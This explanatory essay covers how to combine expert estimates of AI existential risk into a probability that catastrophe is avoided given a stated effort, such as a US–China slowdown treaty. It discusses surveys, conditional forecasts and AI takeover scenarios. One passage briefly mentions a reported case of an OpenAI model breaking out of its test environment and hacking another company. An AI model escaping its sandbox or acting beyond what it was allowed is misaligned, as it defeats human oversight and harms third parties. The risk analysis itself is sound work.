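# Combining expert views into one probability that AI existential catastrophe can be avoided

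## The question and what "with enough effort" can mean

Some researchers who study artificial intelligence think that advanced AI systems could one day kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future. Many of them have estimated the probability of this, known in the field as "p(doom)", and their estimates range from well under 1% to above 90%. A funder or an official cannot plan around both 1% and 90%, and usually lacks the expertise to tell which researchers are right. Statisticians and philosophers have long worked on how to combine several people's probabilities into one, and on when one person should defer to another's judgement. Their methods apply here, but only once a forecaster has decided which probability she wants. Most published figures are for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but someone deciding whether to work on the problem, or to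 fund such work, needs to know the chance of avoiding catastrophe if people make a serious effort.

### Basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is three times as likely as a dry day has a credence of 0.75 in rain.

Odds restate the same belief as p/(1−p), so a credence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, or three to one. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.1. They are useful because large differences near 0 and 1 look small in percentages. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 9 percentage points and going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.9, but each step cuts the remaining risk to a tenth, and they add similar amounts to the log odds, about 2.4 and 2.3.

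An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future or of that future's value. AI systems permanently holding all power against human wishes would count, but a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not if the survivors recovered. Success means that AI causes no existential catastrophe within a stated period. Stating every estimate as a chance of success is simplest, so a published risk of 10% becomes a success probability of 0.9.

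Deference means moving one's credence towards someone else's because that person holds it. A patient defers if she goes from 50% to 80% confidence in a treatment because her doctor is confident in it, without learning anything about the treatment itself.

A person's independent impression is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence if she didn't defer to anyone. Her all-things-considered credence also takes into account what others conclude. Suppose an engineer studies the arguments and arrives at 0.9, which is her independent impression. If she then learns that several careful colleagues say 0.5 and settles on 0.75, then 0.75 is her all-things-considered credence. People who publish estimates of AI risk rarely say which they are giving.

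### Why the question is hard

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, so after a few years people can judge from their record how far to trust them. Nobody will have such a record for AI catastrophe in time to use it, because the relevant period runs for decades and a catastrophe may leave no one to check the forecasts. If a forecast depends on effort that people never make, nobody will learn whether the effort would have worked.

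The disagreement is also very large. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of success, while one who puts it at 90% gives odds of 9 to 1 against. Their odds differ by a factor of about 900. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement about AI, but some arises because people are answering different questions, and a forecaster can remove that part before averaging the estimates.

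### Four claims that sound alike

"With enough effort, humanity can avoid an AI catastrophe" can express at least four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Possibility | Some course of action open to humanity ends in success |
| Conditional forecast | Success is likely if people make a stated effort |
| Unconditional forecast | Success is likely as things will actually go |
| Effect of effort | Extra effort makes success more likely than it would otherwise be |

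Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks AI catastrophe is avoidable in principle but does not expect it to be avoided. He writes about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue, and especially about aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he wrote that none of his argument was about anything being "impossible in principle". He thought that if researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, in his view, they must get the crucial step right at the first attempt, without the retries that science usually allows. He also wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard",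 in an April 2022 post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke and that Kraus (2025) quotes in a review of his later book. His low forecast therefore rests on both the difficulty of the problem and an expectation that people will not make the effort, and a single p(doom) figure would not separate the two.

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in their essay on artificial general intelligence and lock-in, endorsed the possibility more cautiously. They suspected that enough time and effort could produce an adequate solution to alignment, but left open whether anyone would produce one, because their subject was feasibility.

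Some people doubt even this. One critic complained that researchers tend to assert in a single confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, that alignment is solvable in principle, and that they seldom define their terms. In a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, one researcher listed the impossibility of alignment among the reasons for a high risk estimate. Another raised the possibility that human preferences are so incoherent, and depend so much on the path by which people reach them, that no robust win was ever available. These doubts don't prove that alignment is impossible, but a careful forecaster should take them into account and give the possibility claim a probability somewhat below 1.

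Success could be possible even if alignment is unsolvable, because people could decline to build the dangerous systems. "Success is possible" is therefore a weaker claim than "alignment is solvable." Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview. He said he would not necessarily despair if told that no method could align arbitrarily powerful AI, since a method that worked nearly all the time might still exist. Even if told that anything resembling existing techniques would definitely kill everyone, he would have some hope that people would choose not to destroy the world, especially if the evidence was clear enough to convince a broad group.

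The possibility claim is also a poor guide to action. Yudkowsky grants that a century of work with unlimited retries would probably be enough. If "enough effort" means whatever amount suffices, anyone who thinks success is possible must agree that enough effort would achieve it, so the claim has no content. It becomes a forecast only when someone specifies the effort beforehand. An effort condition is a stated level of technical, political and institutional work on AI risk that the forecaster assumes when estimating the probability of success.

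Daniel Kokotajlo's views show how far one person's conditional and unconditional forecasts can differ. In July 2026 his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and so delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict it. Kokotajlo discussed the odds later that month in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Even with Plan A, he saw roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which leaves about 85% for success. He and his co-authors gave Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Under current conditions, he thought it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people. He said that humanity would probably solve alignment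 if it carried out Plan A really well, but that his "all-things-considered view" was that it would not solve these problems in time. By this he meant his forecast of what will actually happen, not a belief adjusted to other people's opinions.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, put the chance of success at around 90% without additional intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. He reported the figure in the Alignment Newsletter, in a summary of four interviews that included Christiano's. He expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to notice the problems and fix them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. His estimate therefore includes a great deal of work by people he did not count as intervening, and should not be read as the chance of success if everyone did nothing.

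Robin Hanson, an economist in the same set of interviews, questioned how much effort would help, at least early on. He thought that perhaps a hundred people should keep an eye on the problem, and that most work would be wasted until the danger became clear or researchers had a concrete design. By his own test, the objection is now much weaker. Researchers have powerful systems to study, and Kokotajlo could point to a case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company.

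### From p(doom) to the conditional probability

Let E stand for the effort condition. The law of total probability connects the conditional and unconditional forecasts:

P(success) = P(success | E) × P(E) + P(success | not E) × P(not E)

The bar means "given". The chance of success is an average of the chance with the effort and the chance without it, weighted by how likely the effort is. A published p(doom), subtracted from 1, gives only the left-hand side. Rearranging the formula gives the number that the forecaster wants:

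P(success | E) = [P(success) − P(success | not E) × P(not E)] / P(E)

Suppose a researcher's p(doom) is 25%, so P(success) = 0.75, and she gives the effort (E) a 40% chance of happening. She has not published P(success | not E), but it must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the possible values of P(success | E). If success were certain without the effort, the cases without it would contribute 0.6 to P(success), leaving 0.15 for the cases with it. P(success | E) would then be 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375, the lower bound. The upper bound is 1, because success could be certain with the effort if P(success | not E) were (0.75 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.58. Her p(doom) of 25% is therefore compatible with any P(success | E) from 0.375 to 1.

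In general, the lower bound on P(success | E) is [P(success) − P(not E)] / P(E), or 0 if that is negative, and the upper bound is P(success) / P(E), or 1 if that is larger. The bounds widen quickly as the effort becomes less likely. When P(E) is no greater than either P(success) or P(failure), they are 0 and 1, so the published figure doesn't narrow the range. With P(success) = 0.75, this happens once P(E) falls to 0.25. Ambitious efforts are usually the unlikely ones, so p(doom) is least informative about them.

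Kokotajlo gives an 85% chance of success given Plan A. An illustrative 40% chance of success without Plan A would fit his view that loss of control is more likely than not. With these figures, if Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, the overall probability of success is 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.40, or about 0.42. If it has a 20% chance, the result is 0.49. Subtracting the corresponding p(doom) from 1 would therefore give only about half of the 85% conditional figure.

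Assuming that effort never does harm is not enough to tighten the bounds. The assumption concerns what effort causes, while P(success | E) is the probability a forecaster should give to success on learning that the effort took place. That probability can be lower than P(success) even if effort never does harm, so the assumption does not narrow the range in the first example to between 0.75 and 1.

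### Learning of an effort and making one

A great effort to reduce AI risk may be evidence that the risk is severe, even if the effort helps. Similarly, learning that a friend is in hospital is bad news about his health, although hospitals mostly make people better. Christiano told AI Impacts that people can do more about the danger as the case for it becomes clearer and stronger, and that he expected the case to be clearer in worlds where the problem really is severe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI 2040 scenario, in which the American government acts after a series of alarming episodes convinces it that the situation is out of control. A forecaster who learned in 2030 that governments had made a huge effort would have reason to think those governments had seen something frightening.

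An invented example with the same totals as before shows the exact difference. Suppose the alignment problem is equally likely to be hard or easy.

| | Chance that people make the effort | Success with the effort | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem is hard | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Problem is easy | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In this example, the effort happens with probability 0.4 and success has probability 0.75. Effort never lowers the chance of success, and it doubles that chance if the problem is hard. But the problem is usually hard when the effort happens, so learning that the effort happened lowers the forecast. P(success | E) is about 0.65, while P(success | not E) is about 0.82.

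Suppose someone makes the effort however hard the problem is. The chance of success is then the plain average of 0.60 and 0.99, or about 0.80, compared with about 0.65 if someone prevents the effort. Statisticians write these quantities as P(success | do(E)) and P(success | do(not E)), where "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. Making the effort raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points, while hearing that it was made lowers the estimated chance by 17. These figures are consistent because only the first is the effect of an intervention.

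The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A civilisation able to make a great effort may be unusually competent, which would also help it in other ways. One of Bensinger's respondents said that a world with tremendous technical work on AI safety would probably also do far more on governance and ethics, and did not know how to handle this as a confounder, a hidden cause that affects both the effort and the outcome. Another said that a society willing to halt everything for a massive research project would have enough slack to remove most of the risk anyway. Christiano similarly argued that incompetent people are more likely to fail at both the technical problem and coordination. Forecasters cannot apply a standard correction because it is hard to know in advance whether fear or competence would have the larger effect.

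Someone deciding whether to support an effort needs the probability under an intervention. Kokotajlo's conditional figure of 85% comes fairly close to it, because he and his co-authors assumed that the effort is made. He told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". But they also gave the United States extra foresight and determination, while leaving other countries to behave naturally. An unusually wise government would help with many things besides the treaty, so some of the 85% may be due to that wisdom rather than to the plan.

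### Early attempts to ask about effort

Forecasters have tried to measure the effect of effort since at least 2019. The early attempts predate the chatbots that made AI risk a mainstream political subject, and their numbers are only of historical interest. The wording of their questions is still instructive.

In his August 2019 interview, Christiano guessed that the failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation, and that really good preparation, something like a thousand people working full time for twenty years, might cut the loss to 5%. If a failure of alignment would destroy the entire value of the future, his guess corresponds to raising the chance of success from 90% to 95%, which roughly doubles the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. But a 10% expected loss could also mean a 20% chance of losing half the future's value. The figure covered only alignment, not other dangers from AI,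 and Christiano said that he had made up the 10% and would give different numbers if asked again. He later put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%.

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues (2021) polled 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies. Expressed as probabilities of success, the mean answer was 77% and the median 90%. They also asked about a world in which longtermists and like-minded people put no further money or work into AI safety and governance, and the mean fell to 68% and the median to 75%. They told respondents to hold everything else fixed, including beliefs about how serious and how tractable the risk is. This makes the question about an intervention, because respondents could not infer from the missing effort that the danger had turned out to be small. But it measures the loss from removing one community's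 work, which need not equal the gain from adding much more work.

Bensinger's May 2021 survey asked about added effort. He sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it might have been because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". For comparison, he told them to imagine ten thousand top researchers collaborating as emulated minds for 200 subjective years, well before human-level AI arrived. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. A companion question asked about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, whatever the reason. The mean answer to that was about 40% and the median 30%.

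An answer of 30% to the question about research is the probability of a failure that enough research would have prevented, not a 70% chance of success with enough research. If research never makes things worse, this equals the gain from the imagined research, P(success | do(E)) − P(success), but it does not determine P(success) itself. A low answer can come from someone who sees little danger or from someone who sees danger that research cannot prevent. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions. Another answered 20% to the research question and 90% to the companion question, and explained that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

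The companion question does not provide the missing level either. Bensinger's two questions overlapped without one containing the other, so their answers cannot be added to get a conditional forecast. Treating the companion question's mean of 40% as the total risk would give a success probability of 0.6 as things stand and, after adding the gain of 0.3, about 0.9 with the research. But for the respondent who answered 98% and 96%, the same calculation gives an impossible probability of 1.02.

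Respondents also imagined different kinds of effort. One wrote that the answer depended on whether the researchers build the AI themselves or give a blueprint to builders who may ignore it. Another disregarded the ten thousand researchers and imagined alignment work that was just much better than it is now. Bensinger described the effort in more detail than most people who ask about AI risk do, but he still could not be sure that his respondents had the same one in mind.

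### Wording the question

A usable question has to specify the outcome, the period, how much effort is made and who makes it. Bensinger's phrase "drastically less" left the outcome unclear. In the discussion that followed, he counted a permanent loss of 10% of the future's potential as a catastrophe, while others reserved the word for cases in which very little of that potential remains. A forecaster can settle this by naming a threshold. The period matters just as much. When Clarke and colleagues limited their question to the next 50 years, the mean chance of success rose from 77% to 88% and the median from 90% to 95%.

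The question should describe the effort in terms that an outsider could check. For example, in Plan A as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. A longer slowdown is not always better, because over time the treaty becomes more likely to collapse and a secret project could achieve more with hidden chips. A question about "as long a delay as possible" would therefore describe a different and perhaps worse policy. The question should also condition on people starting the work, not on its success, because a condition such as "if the treaty holds until alignment is solved" assumes most of the answer.

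The estimate can depend more on who makes the effort than on any other detail. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) described five levels of political will. At the highest, strong international cooperation gives ten years for safety work. At the next three, the US government secures one to three years, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on the problem, or a small team inside a company works with little support. At the lowest, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% at the highest level and 75% at the lowest, which implies a 93% and a 25% chance of avoiding it. Tremlett (2026), opening a discussion thread on AI 2040, lists Greenblatt as a co-author of that scenario, so his 93% and Kokotajlo's 85% are not independent evidence for international cooperation. One commenter on the AI 2040 announcement expected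 less from such cooperation, objecting that the agreement leaves researchers free to publish more efficient methods. The commenter thought that regulating AI research while letting it continue would hardly lower the risk.

A question that fixes all four elements, and that asks about bringing the effort about, could read as follows:

> Suppose that by the end of 2028 the governments of the United States and China put into force an agreement under which each audits the other's large AI data centres, and both forbid the automated AI research that would otherwise bring superintelligence within a few years. Suppose also that AI companies in both countries use the time to work on alignment, and that the danger is no greater than you now believe. What is the probability that, before the end of 2100, AI causes neither human extinction, nor a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future,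 nor a permanent loss of more than half of the future's potential value?

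## What researchers and forecasters say, and who was asked

The large surveys use much looser questions than this one, usually about how likely disaster is rather than whether it can be avoided. Most of the data for a combined estimate still comes from them, so a forecaster needs to know who answered and how they interpreted the questions.

### The main surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the broadest recent source. It covers the fourth round of a survey that Katja Grace has led since 2016. In December 2024 her team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The team asked only some of them the main question, which was how likely advances in AI are to lead to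 human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer implies a 90% chance of avoiding both outcomes, and the mean implies about 82%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania gives quartiles that put this chance between 75% and 99% for the middle half of answers.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. The median answer was 75%, the mean was 66%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

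The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasters answered separately for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a world of rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe until 2100 at 98% in the slow world and 90% in the rapid one.

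| Group and date | People | Outcome to avoid | Median | Mean | Spread | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 95% | 84% | 0–100% | Unconditional forecast |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Part of a sample of 1,580 | The same | 90% | 82% | Middle half 75–99% | Unconditional forecast |
| Leaders on existential risk, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 75% | 66% | 5–95%, middle half 50–86% | Unconditional forecast |
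| LEAP experts, mid-2026, slow progress | Expert panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 98% | – | – | Conditional on AI progress, not on effort |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026, rapid progress | Expert panel | The same | 90% | – | – | Conditional on AI progress, not on effort |

The 90% from AI researchers and the 90% from LEAP concern different events. If AI systems took control of the world without killing many people, that would count as a failure under the researchers' question but not under LEAP's. A disaster that killed a sixth of humanity, and from which the rest recovered, would count as a failure only under LEAP's.

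The question put to the leaders did not mention AI. One respondent attributed most of the risk to later effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of avoiding every catastrophe, so this group's estimate for AI alone would probably be higher than 75%.

### Means, medians and a doubling that overstates the change

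In the first three rows, the mean chance of success is lower than the median. The surveys publish the risk of catastrophe instead, so in their figures the mean is higher than the median. Suppose five researchers give success probabilities of 99%, 98%, 90%, 75% and 40%. Their median is 90% and their mean is about 80%. If the most pessimistic researcher drops from 40% to 10%, the mean falls to about 74% but the median stays at 90%. The most optimistic researchers can't offset that drop because they are already close to 100%.

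The 2024 AI Impacts survey used three versions of its question, and the mean risk across all three was 18.2%. The 49% of researchers who put the risk below 10% contributed at most 4.9 percentage points to that mean, so at least 13.3 points came from the other 51%.

The median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their minds, because respondents tend to answer in round numbers. Between 2023 and 2024 the median risk estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Just 51% of the 2024 respondents gave a risk of 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if a few in a hundred had given lower answers. The response rate also fell from 15% to about 10%, and a different mix of respondents may explain some of the change. AI researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the doubling of the median overstates how much.

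### How far the wording moves the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its question. One was about AI advances in general, another was about advances within the next 100 years, and the third was only about humans being unable to control AI systems. In 2023 the median probability of avoiding catastrophe was 95% for the general version and 90% for the version about control. One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much noise there is in a median from a thousand researchers.

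The way the question was asked had a much larger effect in research linked to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Researchers gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that this group's risk estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A shift of that size would raise a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe to more than 99.9999%.

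AI Impacts doubts that its respondents had such small risks in mind. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally type 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why she would enter 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also give similar or slightly higher risks than those who haven't, which would be odd if reflection led people towards tiny numbers. These are good reasons not to replace a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe with 99.9999%. But the experiment suggests that some people have no stable number in mind and build one from whatever scale they are shown, and a forecaster should be especially wary of estimates very close to 0 or 1.

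The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It brought together 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 80 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. In the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 99.6%. For avoiding an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 88% and about 98%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Even without the seven people who put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, forecasts of the chance of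 avoiding it ranged from 63% at the 5th percentile to more than 99.9999% at the 95th.

Superforecasters sometimes give higher risk estimates than experts. In the 2026 LEAP wave, they gave a 70% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

Respondents also disagree about what disempowerment means. At the 2026 summit, one would not count as disempowerment a future in which humans no longer existed in their present form but humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought this might not make the future bad. AI Impacts concedes the same problem in its own survey, where some written comments mentioned risks other than extinction. News headlines dropped the distinction between extinction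 and other risks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of them in January 2024, all reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

### Who chose to answer

One reader of Grace's (2024) summary of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. If so, the surveys would understate how likely the profession as a whole thinks success is.

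AI Impacts has several replies to the concern that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it paid respondents. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and another 5% of unworried people skipped a question about extinction, the median would not change. AI Impacts also looked separately at researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This group is unlikely to have joined out of alarm, and its median estimate was 95%, the same as the full sample's.

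The 95% completion rate shows that people rarely left the survey once they had started, but not what the 85% who never started believe. In 2024, about 90% never started. The result for people who had thought little about the subject is better evidence, because it makes it hard to attribute the median to a minority of activists. Two smaller known imbalances bias the results in opposite directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher risks. A moderate bias in either direction remains possible.

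The sample is also drawn from six venues where AI companies now publish less, so it probably includes too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could raise or lower estimates of success, because people who expect AI to become very powerful soon may also see more danger in it.

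The summit survey has a much clearer bias. Few people spend their careers on existential risk unless they think the risk is substantial, and this lowers the group's estimate of success. One critic described the process as an echo chamber. He said the organisers invited people partly because they already agreed with a particular set of ideas, gave them memos by the most central figures behind those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

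The organisers accepted that they had selected people who worry about existential risk, but disputed the influence of the memos. They had soon begun to rank the memos by attendees' votes, and they thought many people had probably answered before reading them. Their argument is stronger than the critic's on the probability of catastrophe, because the memos at issue were about how to divide resources between kinds of risk. But it doesn't resolve the problem of selection. A second critic listed five schools of thought about AI risk, including MIRI's, the campaign to pause AI and academic machine learning, and an attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Including more people from MIRI would probably have lowered the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe, and including more academics would probably have raised it.

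Estimates can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a public event about AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event started, their median and mean chances of success were both about 50%, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 95% and a mean of 84%. Part of the gap may come from the difference in dates and from a change to the question, to which the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. If the audience took this to mean that nobody would restrain AI, they were considering a more dangerous scenario than the researchers had.

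*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question as the researchers, and the median answer was again a 90% chance of success. But the models learned from human writing, which may well include reports of these surveys, so a forecaster should not count their answers as 241 further opinions.

### The "3% of AI researchers"

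In April 2026 *Nature* reported that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk, which seems to contradict all of this. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted 3,718 answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories. Malicious use was the most common at about 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%.

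The survey measures priorities, and researchers can give a risk low priority while still thinking it has a substantial probability. If every researcher put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90%, but nearly all of them cared more about fake news this year, the survey would still find about 3%. The team also kept "alignment and control" as a separate category, which received another 4%, and some of those answers may concern the same danger.

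Researchers in both surveys worry more about misinformation than about runaway AI. Among AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, 83% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Those whom AI Impacts asked for a number still put the risk of runaway AI ending in disaster or something similar at about 10%.

The two teams also criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for a probability hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a response rate of only 4%, against its own 15% in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. The figures differ mostly because 7.6% of the people invited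 started the survey, but only about 4% were included in the analysis. AI Impacts counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison, though it is still about half of AI Impacts' rate.

In a smaller poll in October 2026, 30% of 103 researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. These answers can't be converted into a probability of avoiding catastrophe, because "very plausible" might mean 10% to one person and 70% to another, and a system can pose a major risk without causing a catastrophe.

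### What individuals said in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the leading AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Several well-known researchers gave or updated their views in the dispute that followed, which many articles covered, including the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was speaking for himself and considers the risk from present models low. His figure implies less than a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, but success also requires avoiding a permanent loss of control. Greenblatt has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction in about a quarter of cases.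 At that ratio, a 10% risk of extinction would mean a 40% risk of takeover, so Hubinger's figure would imply a chance of success below 60%. He may well think a takeover is more likely to lead to extinction than Greenblatt does, in which case his implied risk of takeover would be lower. A forecaster who records his chance of success as 90% without knowing his ratio is probably overstating his optimism.

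Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He was reacting to a number already in the news and did not claim to have worked out his own, so his agreement should add little weight to Hubinger's figure.

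Christiano, who earlier put the probability of AI takeover at 22%, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He seems to have become more pessimistic, at least about the next few years, but "meaningful risk" is too vague to show by how much.

At the pessimistic end, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that he thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He and Yudkowsky argue in their book that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Because that claim is conditional on somebody building such AI, a reader could accept it and still give a high probability to avoiding catastrophe if she expected governments to forbid building it.

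Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, is much less worried about one proposed route to extinction, a virus made by AI. Making a virus requires the right ingredients, temperature and order of steps, and he thinks an AI system would more likely fail than succeed, since otherwise designing drugs would be very easy. His argument is a reason to lower the probability of an engineered plague, but it is less relevant to a gradual loss of control, which would not require a virus.

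Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects such estimates. She argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that people who predict extinction have not given enough detail for anyone to prove or disprove them. She is right that no one can check these probabilities in time. But an official who must decide whether to restrict AI will act on some view of the risk, written down or not. AI Impacts defends asking for guesses on the same grounds. Khlaaf has given no number, so a forecaster who recorded 100% or 50% for her would misrepresent her. But if she is left out, the average covers only people who think such numbers are worth giving, and they may be more worried than those who don't.

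### Why none of these figures assumes enough effort

The surveys in the table did not specify how much work on AI risk respondents should assume, so each respondent had to make their own assumption. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or severely restricting the technology. Another reader added that low forecasts of catastrophe are no argument against regulation, since the forecasters may be predicting regulation. Some LEAP forecasters did expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

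Two people who both answer 98% may thus hold very different views. The first may think AI is harmless, while the second thinks it is very dangerous but expects a strict treaty. The first would hardly change her answer if the treaty became certain, but the second might drop to 50% if it became impossible.

A respondent's overall probability of success may put only loose bounds on their probability of success given a serious international effort. Suppose one researcher shares the 2024 median of 90% and gives such an effort a 20% chance of happening. By the formula for the bounds, her probability of success given the effort could be anything from (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.5 to 1. For a summit attendee who shares that group's median of 75% and also gives the effort a 20% chance, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

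LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios seem more useful, because an international agreement might work by slowing AI down. The median expert's estimate of the risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. But forecasters aren't told why progress is slow. Current methods may have reached their limits, in which case the danger would have receded by itself. If an agreement slowed progress instead, the methods might still work and someone might use them in secret. The 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe in the slow scenario covers both cases, so it may be too high for a world in which governments hold AI back.

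A forecaster also cannot average the 98% and the 90% into an unconditional figure without knowing how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, gives an earlier result of 23% for rapid progress, but this was a forecast of the share of panellists who would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. An expert who expects 23% of her colleagues to choose a scenario does not necessarily think it has a 23% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the result as the probability of the scenario, and corrected it after a critic noticed the error.

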